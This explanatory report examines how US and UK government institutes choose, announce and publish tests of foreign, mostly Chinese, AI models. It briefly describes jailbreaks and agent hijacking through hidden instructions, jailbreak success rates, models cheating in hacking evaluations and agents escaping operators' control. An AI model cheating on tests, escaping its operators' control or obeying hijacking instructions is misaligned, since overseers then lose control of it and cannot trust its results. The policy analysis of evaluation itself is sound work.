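# How governments choose, announce and test AI models built abroad

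## What it means for a government to test a foreign AI model

The US and UK governments test AI models developed by foreign companies and publish some of the results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does most of this work in the United States. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does it in the United Kingdom. The foreign models CAISI tests come mostly from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. For UK AISI, models from American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are also foreign.

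### What an evaluation measures

A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. The simplest kind uses a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a standard way of marking the answers. Testers put hundreds of questions to the model, software marks the replies, and the share of correct replies is the model's score. UK AISI calls this a common way to assess capabilities quickly. Many newer benchmarks test agents, which are models that use software tools and work through many steps on their own. Their tasks are more like jobs, such as repairing a faulty program or breaking into a simulated computer network.

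A score depends on the test as well as on the model. Testers have to decide, for example, how much computing power an agent may use. UK AISI found that raising this limit changes the measured capability, and even how fast the leading models appear to improve. It also found models cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking skill. A single score therefore means little by itself, so testers usually run several models under the same conditions and compare them. When CAISI evaluated three DeepSeek models in 2025, it ran four American models on the same 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

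Other tests measure how well safeguards work. Safeguards are meant to stop a model from answering harmful requests. Developers can train the model to refuse (model-level safeguards) or add filters that block certain requests and answers (system-level safeguards). Evaluators test safeguards with jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse, and count how often these work. In the DeepSeek evaluation, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. A related test measures agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an agent will read, to make the agent act for the attacker.

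A model can do well on capability and badly on safeguards, or the reverse. A very capable model with strong safeguards may pose less immediate danger than a moderately capable one that helps anyone who asks.

### Open-weight and hosted models

Whether a government needs a developer's permission to run these tests depends largely on how the developer has released the model. A model's behaviour comes from its weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can download it, run it on their own computers and modify it. A hosted model stays on the servers of its developer or of a cloud company. Customers send it text and receive text back, but they never get a copy of the model, and the host can change it at any time.

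Government testers can download an open-weight model just as a student or a company can. The developer cannot refuse or see which questions the testers ask. Since the downloaded copy does not change, another laboratory can repeat the test on the same model a year later. The testers can also train the safeguards away to find out what the model can do without them, which matters because a malicious user could do the same.

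A government can also test a hosted model without the developer's help, but its testers then have only the access of ordinary customers. They reach the model through whatever filters the host has put around it, and their questions pass through the host's servers. To test an unreleased version, or one without safeguards, they need the developer to agree to supply it.

The best American models are mostly hosted, and many of the best Chinese ones are open-weight. CAISI can therefore often test a Chinese model more freely than an American one, if it waits for the release.

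The two categories can overlap. Developers of open-weight models often also sell a hosted version, and other companies can build products on the weights. Airbnb, for instance, runs its customer service agent on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Testing the downloaded weights gives only partial information about such a product, because the company may have trained the model further or added its own filters.

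### CAISI and UK AISI

CAISI began in 2023, under President Biden, as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured and renamed it in June 2025, according to a House Science Committee hearing charter (2026). By the autumn of 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This change followed an executive order that told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). The center's published tests of foreign models carry the name CAISI.

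Lutnick's 2025 instructions told CAISI to evaluate both American and "adversary" AI systems. A month later, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which opens with a statement by President Trump that the country must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". According to NIST's summary, the plan directs CAISI to study frontier models (the most capable of their time) from the People's Republic of China and publish evaluations of them. NIST also lists among CAISI's tasks tracking how widely people adopt foreign AI and looking for security weaknesses and "malign foreign influence arising from the use of adversaries' AI systems". The plan calls for CAISI to conduct "national security-related AI evaluations" (quoted in *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, a commentary by the law firm Steptoe) with security agencies and research institutions.

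The current description of the centre's duties, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, adds backdoors (hidden behaviours that appear only under particular conditions) to the things it should look for. The duties also include guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology and helping to secure American dominance of international standards. So the body that measures Chinese models also has a stake in how American ones fare. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results, Lutnick commented that "American AI dominates". The centre's stake does not make its measurements wrong, but it is a reason to read the scores separately from the official commentary.

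CAISI can sign voluntary agreements with developers, run tests, write guidance and publish what it finds, but it has no authority to make a company hand over a model or to stop a release. Its mandate covers unclassified evaluations and concentrates on risks that testers can demonstrate, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons.

The centre is also small and currently unsettled. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story. One director lost the job within days of his appointment in April 2026, his successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House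 office. Critics worry that this could soften the centre's findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money.

There is also some doubt about whether CAISI still publishes its tests, as the Action Plan requires. In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on the capabilities of leading models. CAISI nevertheless released an assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, a model that came out after that report, and took part in a joint British-American test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. According to the Associated Press, CAISI had stopped publishing its tests by November.

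UK AISI, also set up in 2023, likewise relies on developers' consent for access to unreleased models. It describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing voluntary collaborations", and it has announced partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test advanced models together and to share research and model access. Later that year they jointly evaluated two American models, OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before their release.

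### Two routes to a test

An American developer can give CAISI access to a model so that it can be evaluated before public release. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements to do this since 2024. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* describes them as renegotiated versions of earlier voluntary arrangements. Until then, the administration had taken a hands-off approach to AI. Cybersecurity Dive attributes the reversal to Anthropic's announcement that its model Claude Mythos was too dangerous for public release because it was so good at finding serious software vulnerabilities.

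These agreements give CAISI access that no customer gets. Its staff can study versions of a model with reduced or no safeguards, to get a better idea of what the model could do for someone who bypassed them. Officials from other agencies can take part through a task force, in classified settings where necessary. Testing before release also lets the developer fix problems before anyone has used the model.

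The main drawback is that companies take part only if they want to. It is also unclear which standards CAISI applies. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, argued when the agreements were announced that CAISI needs to publish what it tests for as well as whom it tests with, since "capability assessments are only as good as the threat models behind them". NIST later removed its announcement of the agreements from its website.

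CAISI needed no agreement with Z.ai to test GLM-5.2, a foreign open-weight model, and asked nobody for permission. Z.ai released the weights on June 16, 2026, and CAISI assessed the model afterwards. But everyone else could download the model as soon as it was released, so CAISI could not test it before others could use it. If testers find a weakness in a model like this, they can warn the public and other agencies, but they have no arrangement for the developer to fix it. Even a willing developer could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

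UK AISI has tested American models before release with their developers' help, and Chinese open-weight models after release without such help.

### The White House framework of August 2026

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, added a further process for unreleased models. Under the order, agencies develop a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, sets the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", a group of early users whom the government helps to select.

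The order counts the 30 days for review back from a model's release to trusted partners, which may come before its public release. Press accounts often shorten this to a review in the 30 days before release. The order gives the leading roles to the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, which consult other bodies including NIST, CAISI's parent. It also bars reading these provisions as creating a mandatory licence for new models.

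Officials took AI companies through the resulting framework on August 4, 2026, but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them. According to such people cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the review, a model would be kept in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it.

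The secrecy drew criticism from several sides. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy organisation, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw none for hiding how the programme works. Defenders of the decision cited national security and noted that the document is still changing.

The framework does not cover Chinese open models. Axios's sources said that it leaves out open models and states that nothing in it should restrict them after release. The executive order has no such exclusion, because its threshold depends on a model's cyber capability, regardless of how the developer releases it. According to Mitchell, officials told companies that they might add open-weight models later. Adding them would probably change little for Chinese models, because the framework relies on developers volunteering their models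 before release, and Chinese companies have little reason to do so. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that the exclusion might give Chinese open-source companies a boost. This is plausible because an American company with a closed model faces an extra review, though a voluntary one, while a rival with equally capable open weights does not. But the government has other ways to restrict Chinese models. Officials have considered rules for American companies that host them, and using the Entity List, a trade blacklist that would cut off American access without a licence. By November 2026 they were also discussing whether to make companies disclose their use of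 Chinese AI, but they had not restricted the Chinese developers themselves.

For now, CAISI tests Chinese open models outside the framework, after release and without the developer's involvement. It has no agreement that gives it advance notice of which models are coming or when. It has to decide which of the many new releases to test, whether to announce a test before it has results, how quickly to report given that people are already using the model, and how much of its findings to publish.

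## How governments choose which foreign models to test

CAISI is too small to test every foreign model in depth. Between June and August 2026, Chinese companies released or previewed at least four that attracted international attention: Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. All four appear in The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). CAISI does not appear to have published a rule for choosing which models to test. Its past choices suggest one, but those choices depend on what the government means by "foreign".

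### What counts as foreign

A foreign-developed model is one whose developer is based outside the testing government's country. The developer is the organisation that trained the model and decides how to release it, and it is based wherever the company that controls it has its headquarters. Google DeepMind, for example, works from London but belongs to the American company Alphabet, so its Gemini models count as American even in Britain. CAISI (2026) uses a similar criterion when it describes Z.ai as a "PRC-based company". The definition does not depend on where the servers are or whether the weights are open.

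The definition is hardest to apply when one company builds on another's model. Anysphere, the American company that makes the coding tool Cursor, built Cursor's own model on a base model from Moonshot in Beijing. Anysphere trained the model further and decides who can use it, so by this definition the result is an American model with a foreign base. Whether that classification is right depends on what the testers are worried about. If they suspect that Moonshot put a political slant or a backdoor into the weights, they need to examine the base model and then check whether Anysphere's training removed the problem. If they want to know whether Cursor writes insecure code, they should test Cursor's model, and Moonshot's role hardly matters.

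Congress has paid most attention to the base model a product is built on. Two House committees began an investigation of Chinese models in April 2026 with letters to Anysphere and others (House Select Committee on China, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, 2026). But testers cannot always identify the base model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) pointed out in the resulting report that companies can rename a downloaded model and pass it into other products. A government that looks only at the final developer will therefore miss many products built on foreign models, unless their makers disclose the base.

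A Chinese model running on American servers is still foreign, because its developer is Chinese, but its users do not send their data to China. CAISI usually tests Chinese models in this form. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's hosted service. It warned that tests of hosted versions might give different results, especially for security and safeguards. The scores therefore apply to the model an American company would download, and may not apply to the service that Z.ai sells.

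Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, is as foreign to the United States as any Chinese model, but Lutnick told CAISI to evaluate "adversary" systems, and the AI Action Plan names only China. All the foreign models that CAISI is known to have publicly evaluated are Chinese. Officials do not always distinguish foreign models from adversary ones. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results, Lutnick said they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", according to NIST, although DeepSeek's were the only foreign models in the evaluation.

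For the UK, the leading American models are foreign too. UK AISI has published evaluations of the hacking skills of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, as reported in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, although Britain treats neither company as an adversary. Since nearly all the most capable models come from abroad, knowing that a model is foreign would hardly help UK AISI choose which ones to test.

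### The models CAISI has chosen

The table lists the publicly known CAISI evaluations of foreign models. The interval is the time from the model's release to the publication of CAISI's results.

| Model (developer) | Released | Results published | Days between | CAISI's reason, or how it described the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (DeepSeek) | January 20, 2025 | September 30, 2025 | 253 | The AI Action Plan's instruction to evaluate frontier Chinese models |
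| R1-0528 (DeepSeek) | May 28, 2025 | September 30, 2025 | 125 | The same |
| V3.1 (DeepSeek) | August 21, 2025 | September 30, 2025 | 40 | The same |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 6, 2025 | December 12, 2025 | 36 | No reason; the most capable Chinese model at its release |
| V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | April 2026 | May 1, 2026 | 30 or fewer | No reason; the most capable Chinese model CAISI had evaluated |
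| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | June 16, 2026 | July 17, 2026 | 31 | No reason; probably the most capable open-weight model at its release |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 16, 2026 | July 23, 2026 | 7 | No reason; better at hacking than GLM-5.2 |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | August 14, 2026 (announced) | September 17, 2026 | 34 | The most cyber-capable open-weight model so far |

The long delay for R1 is a little misleading, because the White House only told CAISI to publish such evaluations in July 2025, when R1 was already six months old. For models released since then, CAISI has published its results within six weeks. Some of that time is spent on publication rather than testing. For example, CAISI finished its GLM-5.2 assessment on July 8 and released it nine days later.

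Two of the intervals depend on what counts as a release. Moonshot first offered Kimi K3 as a hosted model and planned to publish the weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out four days before that date, and the institutes ran only a selection of cyber tests because of the way the model was hosted. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If we count from the planned release of the weights, CAISI took about 20 days instead of 34.

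The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has proposed that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese model release. Huxiu's Chinese translation of the think tank's report, *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), summarises the proposal. CAISI has not met that deadline for any model in the table.

Judging by the table, CAISI seems to test a new model when it looks like the strongest yet from a Chinese company, without waiting for it to become popular. CAISI noted in its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking that, a month after release, the model had only 10% as many downloads as R1 had at the same stage, and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

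It is hard to tell whether CAISI is choosing the best *Chinese* model or the best *open-weight* model, because these have recently been the same. Its use of the American model gpt-oss only for comparison in its reports on Chinese models suggests that nationality matters, since gpt-oss beat DeepSeek V3.1 on both hacking benchmarks. But other governments have made similar choices and described them differently. UK AISI examined GLM-5.2 as part of a study of how far "leading open weight models" trail the best closed ones. Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation of GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code on October 30, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

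This inference calls for caution for two reasons. First, CAISI's descriptions of the models are results of its tests, so they cannot be why it chose those models. It must have relied on earlier signs of strength, such as developers' claims or public rankings. (Kimi K3 was third in the world on one such ranking in July, according to The Korea Times.) Second, the table covers only what CAISI published. UK AISI has mentioned internal evaluations of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and CAISI may have unpublished results too.

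The nearest thing to an official rule is the Action Plan's instruction to evaluate "frontier" models from China. CAISI must be using "frontier" to mean something like the most capable in China, since by its own measurements most of these models trailed the American leaders by months. The plan does not specify how close to the top a model has to be, or whether a company's second-best model counts. CAISI's full report on GLM-5.2 describes Z.ai's founding by researchers from Tsinghua University, its stock market listing and its revenue, but does not explain why CAISI picked this model.

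CAISI has been more careful about choosing its tests than about choosing which models to test. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, it committed to a set of benchmarks in advance so that nobody could accuse it of picking the ones on which the model did badly. Committing in advance to a rule for choosing models would protect it from a similar accusation.

### Four rules applied to six models

A government could choose by country of origin, by capability, by number of users, or by whether people use the model in sensitive systems. The next table applies these rules, from Washington's point of view, to six models that were current in the autumn of 2026. Each rule needs a cut-off, and the ones here are only illustrations:

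- **Origin:** the developer is based in China.
- **Capability:** the model has completed a multi-stage simulated cyberattack at least once in a published test.
- **Users:** it was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many models, in the week after October 17, 2026.
- **Sensitive use:** government agencies or operators of critical infrastructure use it.

| Model | Origin | Capability | Users | Sensitive use |
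|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Yes | Yes | No | Unknown |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Yes | Yes | No | Unknown |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Unknown |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | Yes | Unknown | No | Unknown |
| Mistral Large 4 | No | Unknown | No | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | No | Yes | No | Likely |

**Origin** is the easiest rule to apply, because a government can usually look up where a company is headquartered. It also selects the most models, so a small centre would still have to choose among them. If governments took "foreign" literally, Washington would add Mistral Large 4 and London would have to test all six.

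A government choosing by **capability** would test two of the Chinese models and the American one. Kimi K3 completed the British-American network attack in one of ten attempts. The Straits Times article *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the security research firm Irregular found GLM-5.3 completed three of its 13 scenarios at least once, and GPT-6 Astra nine of ten in a separate assessment. Because the tests differed, the results show only that each model can carry out this kind of attack.

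The problem with a capability rule is that nobody knows whether a model qualifies until someone has tested it. Developers' own scores are unreliable. DeepSeek's scores put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, while CAISI put it level with one about eight months old. One solution is to run a cheap test on many models and then study the strongest in depth. Scale AI, an American company, has already run a chemistry benchmark it developed with CAISI on roughly 30 frontier models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

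Setting the threshold is also difficult. Suppose a government decided to test any model within five months of the frontier in hacking. GLM-5.3 would qualify under NIST's estimate, which put it around four months behind the leading American systems. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from the research institute Epoch AI, uses a different index and estimates a gap of six to seven months, which would exclude it. A fixed threshold, like the one in the White House order for unreleased models, avoids this dispute. But officials have classified the benchmarking process behind that threshold, so it does little to show the public that the choice was fair.

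A government choosing by **number of users** would pick DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017. The model processed about 33.6 trillion tokens (the units of text that models read and write) on OpenRouter in the week after its release, according to the Beijing safety group Fangcun AI, cited in Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The rule makes sense because a flaw in a popular model affects more people. But the choice depends heavily on how you count users. OpenRouter serves developers, so its figures leave out people who use a company's own chatbot, and a count of ChatGPT's users might well put an OpenAI model first. Download counts are no better, since a company may download a model once and use it to serve millions of customers. Neither OpenRouter's figures nor download counts would include a model that someone has renamed and built into another product.

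**Use in sensitive systems** is probably the rule closest to what governments care about, but it is the hardest to apply because no public list shows which models run in hospitals, power companies or banks. The government does know what it buys. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, to support evaluations when agencies buy AI for the USAi platform. A rule based on purchases would mostly pick American models, so the table lists GPT-6 Astra as likely. To find the Chinese models in private infrastructure, the government would first need companies to disclose them.

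CAISI's record does not fit any one of these rules perfectly. Of the four Chinese models in the table, it appears to have published evaluations of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, the two that pass the capability test. It does not appear to have published one of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017, despite the model's popularity. CAISI therefore seems to choose models first by origin and then by capability, giving little weight to how many people use them.

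### The argument over choosing by origin

Supporters of choosing models by country of origin point out that China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations, including AI developers, to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work. The House Homeland Security Committee argued that a company adopting a model also takes on the influence of the people who trained it, and that Chinese developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". French and British companies have no comparable duty to a government that Washington regards as a rival.

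The argument for choosing models by country of origin is strong for a hosted model, because the Chinese state could order the developer to hand over what customers type. It is weaker for an open-weight model on American servers, since the developer never sees the data. Someone could still have interfered with the model during training, for example by adding a backdoor. CAISI's reports up to July 2026 do not list a backdoor among their key findings, but that is only weak reassurance, because ordinary benchmarks are not designed to find behaviour that appears under rare conditions. If tampering is the main worry, choosing by origin makes sense, but CAISI would need to run different tests.

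Chinese developers also do not cooperate with CAISI as American ones do. CAISI has agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to models before release, but not with DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai. On this view, it makes sense to choose models by origin and use separate processes for American and Chinese ones.

But this is an argument for testing models from uncooperative developers, wherever they are based. Mistral is not among the companies whose agreements CAISI has announced, so if it released an open-weight model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3, that model could fall outside both processes. Z.ai's two-week delay also suggests that Chinese developers are not all equally careless, though the delay may not have achieved much. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards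 in at least 64% of simulated attempts. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but anyone can check this result by downloading the model.

The main objection to choosing models by origin is that it misses equal risks from models built elsewhere. Someone who wants help breaking into a network does not care where the model was trained. Users can remove the safeguards from any open-weight model, including American and French ones. The Straits Times noted that agents at American companies had independently escaped their operators' control, and that there was no evidence of Chinese agents doing so.

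Defenders can reply that CAISI does test American models, and that the developers of those models can block a dangerous user or fix a fault on their own servers, which nobody can do with downloaded weights. This is a good reason to worry more about open-weight models from any country. The public also gets a lopsided picture, because CAISI has published detailed findings about the weaknesses of Chinese models, while much of what it learns from American developers stays private.

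The other common objection is that choosing by origin looks like trade policy. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which has also put Z.ai on its Entity List, although Americans can still download the company's models. The DeepSeek evaluation compared prices and downloads as well as security, and Lutnick used it to argue against buying foreign AI. The Chinese editors who introduced the translation on Huxiu wrote that talk of such "security threats" is ultimately a way to lobby the US government to suppress China.

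CAISI's results are the best evidence that it isn't only trying to help American companies. It found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and it reported that GLM-5.2 seemed harder to hijack than other Chinese open-weight models. It would have had little reason to publish either finding if helping American companies were its only aim. However, fair measurements don't show that CAISI chose the models fairly. If it tests only Chinese models in public, its public tests can't expose weaknesses in American ones.

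CAISI could address much of this by choosing models according to risk. For hacking and biological weapons, it could test any sufficiently capable model whose developer has not given it access before release, whatever the developer's nationality. This rule would currently select GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which CAISI already chose to test, so adopting it would add little work. CAISI would also have to test a French model if one became capable enough, and possibly an American model from a company that had declined to cooperate.

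Country of origin would still be the right starting point for choosing which models to test for state influence. CAISI found, for example, that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when it was asked in Chinese, compared with 7% in English. Such influence matters more when more people use the model, so CAISI should give more weight to popularity in these choices than it seems to have done so far.

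## Announcing a test before it is done

A government that has chosen a foreign model to test can announce the test in advance or wait until it has results. CAISI usually waits. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation issued interim findings from technical evaluation* (2025), an entry in a technology policy tracker, lists only one event for the DeepSeek evaluation, its conclusion on September 30, 2025.

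A pre-announcement is a public statement, made before any results exist, that a government will test a named model or class of models. Its main use is that people who know about the planned test can later ask what happened to the results.

### What a government can announce

A government can announce the class of models it will test, the name of a particular model, the method, and the date. The more of these details it gives, the easier it is for outsiders to check whether it did what it announced. The table shows which details four statements included.

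| Statement | Class | Named model | Method | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US instructions to CAISI (2025) | "Adversary" systems; frontier models from China | None | Subjects only | None |
| Taiwan on DeepSeek (February 2025) | None | DeepSeek, version not specified | Subjects only | None |
| South Korea's AI Safety Institute (January 2025) | "AI services" | None | None | None |
| UK AISI on Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Leading open-weight models | Kimi K3 | Same tests as for GLM-5.2 | Once the weights were public |

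The American instructions announce only the class of models to be tested. The AI Action Plan tells CAISI to "conduct research and, as appropriate, publish evaluations" of Chinese frontier models, a passage Khanna (2026) quoted in a letter to Lutnick. This wording is loose enough that CAISI could test ten Chinese models in a year, publish two evaluations and still comply.

The class of models chosen for testing can be narrower than this. Britain's AISI said in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that it picked GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro because each was a candidate for the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, and that it would continue to evaluate leading open-weight models. Outsiders can apply the same criterion, so if a new open-weight model tops the hacking benchmarks and no AISI evaluation follows, they have reason to ask why.

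To announce a test method, a government has to say which benchmarks it will use, how many attempts the model gets, and which other models it will run for comparison. CAISI chose its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro in advance. But if a testing body reveals this choice only when it publishes the results, outsiders have to trust that it made the choice beforehand.

Test dates are the hardest detail to promise, because the developer decides when to release a model. No government appears to have published a schedule of the foreign models it plans to test. NIST lists CAISI's duties and UK AISI lists its finished work, but neither lists future targets. The 72-hour deadline that the Center for a New American Security proposed would create something close to a schedule, since the 72 hours would begin with each major Chinese release.

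### Taiwan and DeepSeek

Taiwan's government announced a test of a model it had already banned. On January 31, 2025, the Ministry of Digital Affairs barred government agencies and critical infrastructure from using DeepSeek's products, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Digital Affairs adopted order blocking use of DeepSeek products* (2025). On February 10, Digital Minister Huang Yen-nun said that the public-sector ban would stay but that the ministry planned to evaluate DeepSeek to understand its capabilities, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan continues ban on DeepSeek over security concerns* (2025).

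The ministry gave the work to the National Institute of Cyber Security, which was to look at security weaknesses and misinformation. A deputy minister, Herming Chiueh, said the security part was meant to ensure that data processed by DeepSeek did not travel back to the company's servers. The two parts need different tests. Testers find out where data goes by watching the network traffic of an app or a hosted service. They study misinformation by questioning the model and marking its answers, which they can do with a downloaded copy. As reported, the announcement did not specify which DeepSeek model or product the institute would test.

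What happened next is unclear. An automatically generated entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, *DeepSeek Security Risks Raise CCP Surveillance Concerns* (2025), dated February 25, states that DeepSeek "failed cybersecurity tests" but does not identify the tests. The OECD warns that the monitor does not represent its official views. On March 12, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan minister warns of DeepSeek data privacy risks* (2025), Huang said that the government could restrict the app under the Personal Data Protection Act if it sent personal data to backend servers, and that the matter was still under observation. Chiueh had expected the evaluation to determine whether the app sent such data.

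The announcement did little besides draw attention to that silence. Because the ban came first, a test could have affected officials' use of DeepSeek only if the ministry was willing to lift the ban after a good result.

Taiwan has approached American developers differently. Its digital ministry, MODA, met Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to discuss submitting their language models to its AI Product and System Evaluation Center, and recorded a positive response. Like DeepSeek's models, these were built abroad, but their developers heard about the testing directly and could take part in it.

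### Britain and Kimi K3

Britain's AISI has made the most specific pre-announcement so far. In its July 2026 study of open-weight models, it wrote that it intended to test Kimi K3 "on this same basis" once Moonshot published the weights, which it expected at the end of the month. Clark (2026) quoted the sentence in *Import AI 465* on July 20, so AISI announced the test at least three days before any results appeared.

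"This same basis" was a specific commitment, because the study described its tests in detail. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, with a limit on computing power, and then ran each model ten times on a simulated attack on a company network. It estimated from the scores that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro trailed the best closed models by four to seven months. Readers of the announcement could therefore expect a comparable estimate for Kimi K3.

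On July 23, UK AISI and CAISI published results from testing the hosted version of Kimi K3, without waiting for the weights. They used a benchmark of 41 tasks in which the model tries to turn a software flaw into a working attack. They also ran the network attack, with the same number of attempts and the same limit as before. They ranked Kimi K3 between GLM-5.2 and the leading American models but did not give a lag in months.

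Moonshot later released the weights, according to TechInformed, which met AISI's condition. But by late November, UK AISI's blog listed no second evaluation of Kimi K3. The institute may have run the 70 tasks without publishing the scores, or it may have decided that the joint assessment was enough. Testing Kimi K3 sooner than promised was probably more useful to people deciding whether to defend against it. Still, readers can tell that a second evaluation is missing only because AISI announced one. If it had promised only to keep testing open-weight models, the July assessment would have looked complete.

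### Other governments

South Korea's government has tested many AI models but announced almost nothing about them. In January 2025 Kim Myung-joo, who heads its AI Safety Institute, said that the institute would evaluate various AI services and keep the results confidential. Asia Economy's *AI Safety Research Director* reported the interview, in which Kim also noted that institutions still used different criteria and tools. By August 2026 the institute had evaluated 42 models from Korea and abroad, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026). It had published results for one, Kanana, from the Korean company Kakao. Kanana scored higher on safety than models from Meta and Mistral, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025).

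The explanation may be innocent, since a first public evaluation is easier to arrange with a domestic company. But the confidentiality did not seem to apply equally to everyone. On February 17, 2025, a month after promising confidentiality, Kim told an emergency forum that people could easily get methods for making weapons of mass destruction and code for hacking from DeepSeek, according to Asia Economy's *Find Weapons of Mass Destruction and Cyber Hacking Information Easily on DeepSeek*. It is unclear whether he was relying on his own institute's tests or someone else's.

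Digital Today reported that the institute has also signed an agreement with OpenAI, a foreign developer, to share methods for evaluating high-risk uses. The agreement does not commit anyone to test a particular model. Australia's May 2026 agreement with UK AISI is similar and covers best practice and shared research.

Japan's digital minister, Taira Masaaki, warned officials in early 2025 to avoid DeepSeek until cybersecurity concerns were resolved, according to an editorial in the Taipei Times (2025). The editorial mentions no plan for a test that could resolve them. More than a year and a half later, Japan evaluated GLM-5.3, a different company's model.

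*EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in October that EU agencies were evaluating Chinese models on secure infrastructure. A press report makes the testing public but does not oblige the agencies to publish anything. Neither India nor Australia seems to have announced a test of a named foreign model.

### Preventing selective publication

The strongest argument for announcing tests in advance is that governments like some results better than others. A government that wants to promote its own country's models will welcome evidence that foreign ones are far behind, while one that wants money for cyber defence may prefer evidence that they are close. Officials can give the public the wrong impression without falsifying anything, by publishing some tests and leaving out the rest.

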